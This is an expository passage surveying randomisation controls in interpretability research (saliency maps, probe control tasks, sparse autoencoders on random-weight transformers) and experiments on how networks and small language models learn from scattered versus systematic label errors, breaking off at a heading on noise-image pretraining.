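A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a category would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have invented many variants that look cleaner.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several variants of saliency maps with a procedure inspired by the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. They shuffled the training labels of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and trained networks to fit more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. They then compared these networks' maps for the test images with maps for the same images from networks trained on the true labels.

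| Method | What the map shows | Effect of training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | Changed substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Important regions, taken from the last convolutional layer | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values set to zero on the way back | Changed, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence |
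| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Signs changed, but the shape of the digit stayed visible |

All of these maps changed to some degree, so the test doesn't neatly separate methods that depend on the labels from methods that don't. But for the methods in the last two rows, someone who saw only the map from the shuffled-label network could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

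The clearest evidence against guided backpropagation comes from a separate test that randomised the weights instead of the labels. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. In one case, the maps for a network that estimated patients' ages from X-rays of their bones were virtually indistinguishable from those for a network with completely random weights. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, makes similar pictures without a network or any training data.

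Multiplying by the input explains the last row of the table. Suppose an image has four pixels, two of them black (0) and two white (1), and two networks have unrelated gradients:

| Pixel | Gradient, true labels | Gradient, random labels | Product, true labels | Product, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
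| 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The signs of the products differ, but a map of their absolute values marks the two white pixels for both networks. A digit on a black background will likewise show up in such a map, whatever the network has learned.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the random-label test on MNIST with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps from the random-label network looked random, with almost no trace of the digit. They also tested a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative, and its word scores looked quite different after training on random labels, even though a standard measure of their quality barely changed. The multiplication matters less in text because a word's score is a sum over many coordinates, in which positive and negative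 values tend to cancel.

### Random tags for words

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen internal activations to find out what information they contain. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy. The activations may represent grammar, or they may only identify each word, leaving the probe to learn which words are usually nouns.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates these possibilities with a control task that gives each distinct word a random tag. The tags are drawn from the same 45 as the real ones, with about the same frequencies. The word "cat" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, but they have some structure, because a word keeps its tag wherever it occurs. A probe can therefore beat chance on new sentences by recognising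 the words and remembering their tags. Zhang and colleagues had drawn a label separately for every example, so memorising those labels does not help on new examples.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, using news text. Accuracies are given as percentages and selectivity in percentage points.

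| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags, but it was much better at memorising arbitrary ones. Its 97.3 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which limited memorisation in the image networks of Arpit and colleagues, didn't help here, and selectivity fell slightly to 4.1.

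A second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Its control randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A multilayer probe scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0 and 82.4, a selectivity of 6.6. The negative figure means that the three rules were easier to learn than grammar, so selectivity is hard to compare between tasks. It also doesn't show that the multilayer probe failed to detect grammar, because its 3.3-point lead over the bilinear probe on the real task may reflect information about sentence structure that the bilinear probe can't extract.

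Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers, and included an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors with random weights. These are the results for a linear probe on parts of speech:

| Source of activations | Real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than a probe on random weights. But random tags are harder to recover from the second layer, which suggests that the probe's accuracy on real tags depended less on the identity of each word and more on something ELMo had learned.

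That reading conflicts with the idea that a control task measures only the probe. The probe was the same in all three rows, so the differences in control accuracy must come from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection, questioning the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random task. Random tags depend on word identity, which language models represent. The paper's method, which prompts a language model to do the tagging, scored 74.48 percent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

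Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), from the same month, adapts them to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers insert it elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels.

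The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). Against the shuffled labels, selectivity averaged 0.263 on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.284 on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on had positive selectivity, so they were detecting more than position.

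### Random weights and real text

Since 2025, much of the debate about controls has concerned sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features chosen from a dictionary of thousands. To judge whether a feature is interpretable, researchers have a language model describe what the passages that activate it have in common, then check how well the description predicts where the feature is active in other text.

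Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. They reported this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, previously titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

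This control randomises the weights and keeps the data unchanged. The trained and randomised models both receive ordinary text, and a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an input vector x is a combination of a few active features, x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are the feature directions. After a random layer multiplies x by W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an autoencoder may be able to recover those features. A feature that responds to one particular word can therefore be described accurately even if the model has learned nothing.

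Heap and colleagues also ran the reverse control, which kept the trained weights and randomised the input. They replaced a token's vector with new Gaussian noise each time the token occurred, and the interpretability scores fell to near chance. So the scores depended heavily on tokens having consistent vectors, and much less on training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, which would be expected if features there become more abstract. In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models, and claim only that a high average interpretability score can't establish this.

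Later work mostly supports this narrower conclusion. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. Autoencoders on the trained model did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automatic interpretability. Those on the random model scored higher on one test, but *SAEBench* cautions against giving this result much weight, because the test measures changes in the accuracy of probes, which start from a lower accuracy on a random model. Probes that used the activations directly were 94 percent accurate on the trained model and 84 percent accurate on the random one.

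Training the autoencoder repeatedly gives a sharper contrast between trained and random networks. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different starting weights. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of such stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions could still score highly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's activations without an autoencoder. It detected none of 175 candidate features in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between the input vectors of related words.

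Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. However, in the version that did best at reconstruction and editing, training could still move the feature directions, as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. Training could therefore determine up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length. In one comparison, this version explained 79 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent for a normal autoencoder and 58 percent for a version with completely frozen directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests,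 not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### When a failed check is misleading

A method can fail a randomisation check for reasons that have little to do with its quality. One is the measure of similarity. Many saliency studies use the structural similarity index, which for two patches A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out, a method that returned fresh noise every time would get almost perfect marks, because its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated. They also blurred parts of images to see which ones affected a network's answer. On this test guided backpropagation did much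 better than plain gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation check.

Some similarity between the maps is also correct. If a network's early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the later layers cannot depend on it, so an accurate map should leave the grass unmarked even after someone randomises the later layers. Binder and colleagues make this argument about random weights, but a similar one applies to random labels. A network trained on random labels still encodes its inputs, and Maennel and colleagues found that its first-layer filters align with the statistics of the images. Its maps can overlap with those of a normal network because the two networks have something in common.

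The images can cause the same problem. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) notes that a digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a correct map and a map from a random network may both mark it. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps from the trained network marked the espresso, while maps from a random network marked both photographs. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. Yona and Greenfeld tested only random weights, but the label test of Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of single-object images and has the same weakness.

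### What a random control must hold fixed

A control supports conclusions only about the thing it randomises, so everything else should stay as it was.

| Control | Randomised | Held fixed | What a similar result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, label test | Labels the network trains on | Images, architecture, high training accuracy | The map doesn't depend on the link between images and labels |
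| Hewitt and Liang | Labels the probe trains on | Network, text, type of probe | The probe could have memorised its answers |
| Heap and colleagues, random weights | The network's weights | Text, architecture, autoencoder settings | The score doesn't require a trained network |
| Heap and colleagues, noise inputs | Vectors for the tokens | Trained weights, autoencoder settings | The score doesn't require consistent inputs |
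| Korznikov and colleagues | Part of the autoencoder | Trained network, text | The score doesn't require a fully learned dictionary |

Changing only the property being tested takes some care. Random weights can differ from trained ones in size as well as pattern, so Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. The resulting networks resembled the trained models more closely than the models' starting weights did. In a label test, the network trained on real labels and the one trained on random labels should fit their training labels about equally well. Otherwise, a difference between their maps may only mean that one network hadn't finished training. Shuffling the labels instead of drawing new ones keeps the number of examples in each category the same.

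The control must also let the probe use the shortcut that might explain the result. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new tag for every occurrence of a word, no probe could have learned anything useful for new sentences, and every probe would have looked selective. In the 2026 study of written-out reasoning, the shortcut was position, so the controls had to preserve it. That study also gave each control probe the same architecture and weight penalty as the real one.

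Researchers should test the comparison measure on cases where they know the answer. For example, noise should not count as a good explanation, and an edge detector should fail a test of whether explanations depend on the model. The test images should include some that ought to produce different maps for a trained and an untrained network.

Even a well-designed control rules out only one alternative explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found apparently meaningful activity because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper recommends testing findings against random networks but calls this a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all fit a trained network better than a random one. A probe that beats its control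 shows that information is present in the activations. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the activations and seeing whether the network's answers change.

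## Random errors mixed with true answers

A control with random labels removes every true answer from the data. Ordinary training data contain both true and false answers, because annotators make mistakes, search engines return the wrong pictures and websites contradict one another. A learner can still learn the true answers when most of its data are wrong, if the errors are scattered. Errors that all follow one rule are much harder to overcome.

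### Majority arithmetic

Suppose someone redraws 90 percent of the labels in a ten-category collection, choosing each new label uniformly at random from the ten categories. Of the frog pictures, 10 percent keep the label "frog" and another 9 percent get it back by chance, so "frog" appears on 19 percent of them and each of the nine wrong labels on 9 percent. In general, redrawing a fraction p of the labels from K categories leaves the true category with a share of 1 − p + p/K and gives each wrong category p/K. The difference is 1 − p, so the true label remains the most common until every label is random. Since some redrawn labels come out unchanged, the share of labels that change is p − p/K, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. In this example that is 81 percent.

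Now suppose that one rule produces all the errors by labelling some of the frogs "truck". If it mislabels half of them, the two labels are equally common, so frequency gives no reason to prefer either. If it mislabels 60 percent, "truck" is the more common label. With a single rule, the correct label is no longer the most common once errors pass 50 percent, but with scattered errors it can remain the most common even when errors outnumber correct labels by almost nine to one.

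*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves the first half of this arithmetic for classifiers that would learn the correct label probabilities from unlimited data, a class that includes some deep networks. With enough examples, these classifiers approach the best possible accuracy as long as evenly spread errors affect less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of categories. For ten categories, that limit is 90 percent.

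Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, extended the theory to errors that depend on the image. They measure how much of the true category's lead over the other categories remains in the noisy labels. Suppose an image certainly belongs to the second of three categories, and noisy labeling assigns such images to the first, second and third categories 30, 60 and 10 percent of the time. The true category leads its closest rival by 0.3, compared with 1 under clean labels, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. If a wrong category is the most likely noisy label, the strength is zero.

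Let the strength exceed κ everywhere except on a fraction ε of the inputs. A learner that simply fits n noisy examples as well as it can, ignoring the noise, then has an expected error above the best possible of at most about

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

leaving out logarithmic factors. V measures the complexity of the set of classifiers, which must include the best one for the noisy labels. More data shrink the second term but not the first. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method using only the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. Where a wrong answer is the most common one, collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

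This counting assumes that the learner can pool its examples. Most training images appear once, with one label, so the learner can't compare several labels for the same image. It has to treat different frogs as instances of the same thing, and whether it does so depends on its inductive bias. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020), Li, Zhang and colleagues propose that a network resists noise when its architecture suits the true function better than it suits the function that generates the errors. They proved this only for a simplified case. In one experiment, they trained a network to find the largest number of connections of any node in a graph, and added an error averaging 10 to the training answers. The network's answers on new graphs were far off, but its internal activations still varied linearly with the true values. It had learned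 to count connections because its architecture matched the task, but the training data gave it no way to correct for the average error of 10.

### Image classifiers with partly random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues redrew each CIFAR-10 label at random with probability p and trained networks until they fitted every label. Test error rose steadily with p. When all labels were random, it reached 90 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The networks learned from the remaining signal while memorizing the errors, but they did much worse than a majority vote over the labels would suggest.

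Replacing correct labels with random ones adds errors and also leaves fewer correct examples. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated these effects by keeping all the correct examples and adding α randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST with α = 100, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label were random. A four-layer convolutional network still classified 91 percent of clean test images correctly, while a simple perceptron classified 40 percent correctly. On CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for every correct one, a large network reached 85 percent accuracy.

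Such results need a lot of data, and a simple calculation predicts how the amount grows with the noise. If there are α random labels for every correct one, n labels for a category include n/(1 + α) guaranteed correct ones. This is also the true label's expected lead over any one wrong label. Chance fluctuations in that lead grow roughly as √n, so n must grow as (1 + α)² to keep the lead safely above them. The number of correct labels must therefore grow in proportion to 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should require about 4.6 times as many correct labels. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed five times as many, 10,000 instead of 2,000.

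With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, biasing the errors towards particular wrong categories made little difference until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the true one. The source of the wrongly labelled images mattered more. Images from outside the ten categories did about half as much damage as mislabelled images from inside them. Images of static did no noticeable damage, because static labelled "truck" gives no evidence about how to label a frog.

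This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the distinction between scattered and systematic errors. Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, found that errors from real data collection have more structure than random relabelling, and are easier to fit but less harmful. They gathered 426,500 small images by searching keywords for the CIFAR-10 categories. About half the labels were wrong, but many of the mislabelled images belonged to no category, such as a screenshot labelled "dog". A ResNet18 trained on this set and stopped early got 92.2 percent of test images right, compared with 85.2 percent after training on the clean set. The noisy set was more than eight times as large, so it contained several times as many correct labels. At the best stopping point, the network fitted nearly all the correct labels and few of the wrong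 ones, since networks tend to learn shared patterns before noise.

The correct label can also remain the most common one when the errors come from people. One set of human labels for CIFAR-10 uses a wrong label for an image whenever any of its three annotators gave one, which makes 40 percent of the labels wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong category is the most common label for at most about 4 percent of images. They took features from a network pretrained without labels and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels, which gave 95.7 percent accuracy on clean test images. A full network trained on noisy labels did worse as the noise increased, because it was flexible enough to fit individual mistakes.

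### Copying the error rate

A network that fits every wrong label in its training data may repeat the errors at the same rate on new data. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, relabelled 30 percent of the cats as objects, and trained a network until it fitted every label. On new images, the network classified roughly 30 percent of cats as objects and made few extra mistakes on other animals. The only labels were "animal" and "object", so the network must have distinguished cats from other animals by itself.

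If 70 percent of the cats are labeled "animal", the best strategy is to call every cat an animal. The network behaved more as if it picked a label at random from those it had seen on similar images. In another experiment, the researchers relabeled each image in one category as another category with probability p. An ideal classifier would switch abruptly from the first label to the second at p = 0.5, but the network's error rate on new images stayed close to p throughout.

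Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that a network reproduces the distribution of its training labels, errors included, across any grouping of the inputs that it could learn to recognise. If L(x) is the group of an input x, y its training label and f(x) the network's answer, the pairs (L(x), f(x)) on new data should have nearly the same distribution as the pairs (L(x), y) in the training data. They proved this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each new input the label of the most similar training example. When 30 percent of the training cats have the wrong label, such a classifier mislabels new cats at a similar rate, because the nearest training image to a new cat is usually another cat. The effect disappeared when they stopped training a network before it had fitted the errors, and when they used a multilayer perceptron, which is bad at telling cats from dogs.

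With 90 percent of labels redrawn, a learner that votes for the most common label would be right almost every time, while one that samples from the labels would be right 19 percent of the time. Sampling would also produce the steady rise in error that Zhang and colleagues observed. The networks of Rolnick and colleagues came closer to voting. Their main experiments repeated each image with many conflicting labels, which no classifier can fit at once. Repetition can't fully explain the result, because a smaller test without repeated images gave essentially the same accuracy.

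### Correct sums beneath memorised errors

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test, because a rule determines every true answer. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. They trained the networks on half of all possible pairs, with random answers for 35 percent of them. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the errors and still got nearly every new sum right. The sampling conjecture would predict wrong answers to about a third of the new sums, but Nakkiran and Bansal limit it to natural data, which excludes a table of sums.

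With weight decay, the networks stopped reproducing the false training answers and gave the true sums instead, so training accuracy settled near 65 percent while test accuracy was 100 percent. Doshi and colleagues found that hidden units with weights that rise and fall periodically computed the sum, while the others stored the false answers. Removing the least periodic units made the networks reproduce fewer false answers but barely changed their accuracy on new sums. With too many errors or too little data, the networks only memorised the training answers.

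A network that gives wrong answers may still have learned the rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80 percent of the answers false. At that level, the true sum is still 28 times as common as any particular wrong one. The networks did poorly on new sums because the weights that stored the false answers interfered. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each hidden unit's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect.

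This filter uses knowledge of what a correct solution looks like, but it doesn't set the phases of the waves (where their peaks fall). Training on addition had already given the phases the relation that addition requires, and training on subtraction gave them a different one. When Liu and Lu selected whole units without knowledge of the correct solution, accuracy improved much less. They also found that when every update used the whole dataset, networks fitted false labels slightly before true ones early in training, so networks don't always learn patterns before noise.

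Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, saw a similar layering in small transformers that added four-digit numbers. Five percent of the training sums had answers that were wrong in every digit. The model first learned to add, and gave the correct first digit even for problems whose training answers were false. It memorised the false answers later. Even then, for about half of these problems, the correct digit could still be read partway through the network, before a later layer replaced it with the memorised one. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Erasing the mentor's identity from the model's activations also made it worse at recalling false answers it had memorised, although recalling them did not logically require knowing the mentor.

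### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

In these arithmetic experiments, the true answer was much more common than any single false one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed that advantage for each problem by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 generated mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation.

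The corpora differ in how the errors arise. In the random condition, one step of the wrong solution contains a plausible but arbitrary mistake. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a random error might give 2x + 11. The coherent condition uses coherent errors, which in this report are false answers produced by applying the same false rule to every problem of a type. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the answer is 2x + 5, and anyone who knows the rule can predict it.

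The usual test of what such a model favours compares the probability it gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one wrong solution. This comparison is biased towards the correct solution when several errors are possible. Suppose there are N possible errors and the model can't predict which one the corpus contains for a given problem. If it only reproduces frequencies, it gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5/N to each wrong one. With N = 10, the correct solution gets 0.5 and each error gets 0.05, although correct and wrong solutions have equal total probability.

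Krestnikov therefore adds up all the errors that the generator could have produced:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that copies frequencies scores 0.5/(0.5 + N × 0.5/N) = 0.5, whatever N is. The table compares this share with pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher average probability per token than the one error in the corpus.

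| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

Pair accuracy suggests a strong preference for the truth at every model size. The aggregate share shows one only in the largest model, where the correct solution gets 59.0 percent of the probability, nine points more than copying would give it. No model favours the truth over coherent errors. Scores against coherent errors fall slightly below 50 percent mainly because the wrong solutions are shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. With solutions of equal length, the scores range from 46.7 to 49.3 percent.

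A weak model spreads probability over strings that never occurred, and the aggregate share counts all of it against the truth, so the small models' low scores with random errors don't mean that they favour falsehood. On a related set of problems with no errors in training, an 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7 percent, but one with 3.5 million scored only 64.1. This stray probability could hide a small preference for the truth. On a second corpus, where each problem had either a right or a wrong solution, the preference appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million.

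The effect persisted with more random errors. With four wrong solutions for each correct one, copying the training proportions would yield 20 percent for the correct answer, and the 86-million-parameter model yielded 36.1 percent. But when most of the solutions followed a coherent false rule, the smallest models preferred the false answer in most comparisons, 72 percent when the rule produced 60 percent of the solutions and 90 percent when it produced 80 percent. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one possible false answer.

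Splitting the errors distorts a measure of preference, but it also affects the answers people get. A model that writes its most probable answer can be right even when the true answer has less than half the probability, because the rest is spread over different wrong answers. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write solutions this way, those trained with random errors got 52.8 percent right, and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5 percent right.

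### Two failed tests of compression

Copying frequencies would give exactly 50 percent, so the extra nine points need another explanation. Krestnikov started from the idea behind two-part codes. A compact rule covers all the correct solutions, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A learner that favours short descriptions might therefore favour the truth, and should stop favouring it when the errors also follow a compact rule. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, the main evidence for this mechanism was an experiment with several false rules. The current version withdraws that claim and reports that a second test failed as well.

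The first test gave each type of problem N short false rules and chose one at random for every problem, so a learner would have to store both the rules and which one applied to each problem. In models with 3.5 million parameters, going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47.0 to 79.1 percent. This rise came from splitting the false probability between more answers, not from the extra storage. The aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, and it fell to 38.7 percent with ten rules.

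The second test used one fixed rule of adjustable length. It replaced the product a × b with a × b plus an offset from a table of L numbers, selected by the remainder of a divided by L. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so if models penalised false rules by their length, the truth's share should have risen with L. At 86 million parameters, the aggregate share was 55.6 percent for one offset, 51.9 for four, 52.6 for 16 and 51.3 for 64. Comparing the truth only with the false answer in the corpus would have shown a rise from 55.6 to 71.8 percent. That rise would have been misleading, because models that hadn't learned the table spread their probability over its entries.

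The version with one offset is also an exception to the main result. It always adds the same number to the first product, so it is a coherent rule with a single false answer. Yet the true answer scored above 50 percent in models of every size, and reached 62.6 percent in the smallest. Unlike the other coherent rules, this one corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the remaining steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result. Models can therefore favor the truth over some consistent errors, but nobody yet knows which properties of a rule determine this.

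### Errors a model can learn to predict

Another experiment varied how predictable the errors were by changing the selector, the procedure that decided which false answer went into the corpus. Each problem had about 17 possible false answers, and the aggregate share always counted all of them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn which error to expect. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. No model learned the version that used all the numbers in the problem.

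These are the aggregate shares on new problems, with solutions of equal length:

| How the corpus chose its false answers | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| From all the numbers in the problem | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| From three digits | 48.8 | not tested |
| From two digits | 49.2 | not tested |
| From one digit | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| By one coherent rule | 49.9 | 49.3 |
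| No false answers | 97.2 | 99.0 |

A selector that uses all the numbers is as deterministic as one that uses a single digit, but its errors look random to a model that can't work out the rule. The truth kept its advantage both with these errors and with truly random ones, but lost it when the model could at least partly predict the error. The outcome therefore depends on whether the particular learner can find the pattern, much as epiplexity depends on the learner's computing limits.

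The 43 percent is harder to interpret. A model that had fully learned the one-digit selector would give half its probability to the truth and half to the expected error, for a score of 50. Of the probability the models gave to these two answers, about 65 percent went to the correct one. They also gave some probability to other false answers, which lowered their score. They may have shifted towards the false system as a whole, or just have been less sure of the correct answer. The random and one-digit corpora also contained different problems. The experiment is better evidence that predictable errors remove the truth's advantage than that models come to prefer those errors.

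It's also unclear how much the advantage over random errors depends on the architecture. The models in the table use a newer design than the smaller models. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design scored 51.2 percent with random errors, too close to 50 to count as a clear preference.

### Consistent falsehoods in ordinary text

Krestnikov also tried the comparison on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One set of false versions replaced each name, place or date with a random one of the same type. The other used fixed substitutions, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on equal mixtures of true and false paragraphs, models of up to 86 million parameters scored the true version of a new paragraph above the consistently false one in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of comparisons, showing no preference for the truth. The training text had as many altered paragraphs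 that put Tokyo in Japan as original ones that put Paris in France, and both sets were internally consistent.

With random substitutions, the true paragraph won about 70 percent of comparisons, but this doesn't show a preference for truth. A typical paragraph has eight replaceable items and an enormous number of possible false versions, so a model that only copied frequencies would give the true version the higher probability in nearly every comparison. Even paragraphs with a single replaceable item had about 2,800 false versions. A model trained only on true text gave the true version only 5.6 percent of the total probability, so that share can't measure a preference in single-item paragraphs either.

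Nothing in the data distinguishes a true rule from an equally common and equally predictable false one, because swapping the names "true" and "false" would leave every training example unchanged. A learner that favours one of them must do so because of its inductive bias or because other data conflict with the false rule. Krestnikov tested the second possibility by linking problems so that an answer in one area could be checked in another. A model with 86 million parameters reached 60.5 percent pair accuracy against coherent errors, compared with 51.4 percent without the links, but the aggregate share was not measured for this version.

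A language model trained to predict text therefore learns what is predictable in the text, which matches the truth when the errors are unsystematic. Theory and many experiments on images support the role of frequency, but the evidence about coherent errors that appear as often as the true answers comes largely from one author's small models and artificial problems. Common misconceptions are a natural example of coherent error, since many people repeat the same false claim in similar words. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), models trained only to predict text do reproduce factual errors from their training data, and later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

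## Noise images and meaningless sequences as pretraining data

The models in Krestnikov's experiments learned from solutions that were right or wrong. Pictures of overlapping coloured squares and strings of brackets are neither, yet pretraining on such data can prepare a network for photographs or language. Most of these data have structure because the programs that generate them follow rules. For example, later squares hide the ones beneath them, and each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. Researchers can weaken these rules, or remove them entirely to leave static or shuffled symbols, to find out how much structure a network needs to learn anything reusable.

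### Comparing images without labels

A noise image has no category, so the network needs a training task that doesn't use labels. In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the colours. The network turns each copy x into a list of numbers f(x), scaled to length 1. Training then pulls together the lists for copies of the same image and pushes apart the lists for different images. One version of the loss adds two terms:

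E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + log E[exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)],

where x and x⁺ are copies of the same image and x and y come from different images. A network that gave every image the same list would bring the first term to zero, its lowest value. But the second term would then also be zero, which is its highest value, and it falls as the lists spread out. To reduce the sum, the network has to find something that two crops of one image share and other images lack.

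As in the experiment of Anagnostidis and colleagues, the altered copies give the network something to predict, because one carries information about the other.

After pretraining, researchers train a linear probe on the network's frozen activations, using correctly labeled photographs. If the probe does well, the activations must separate classes such as frogs and ships, even though the network itself was never trained on pictures of them.

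### Which kinds of noise work

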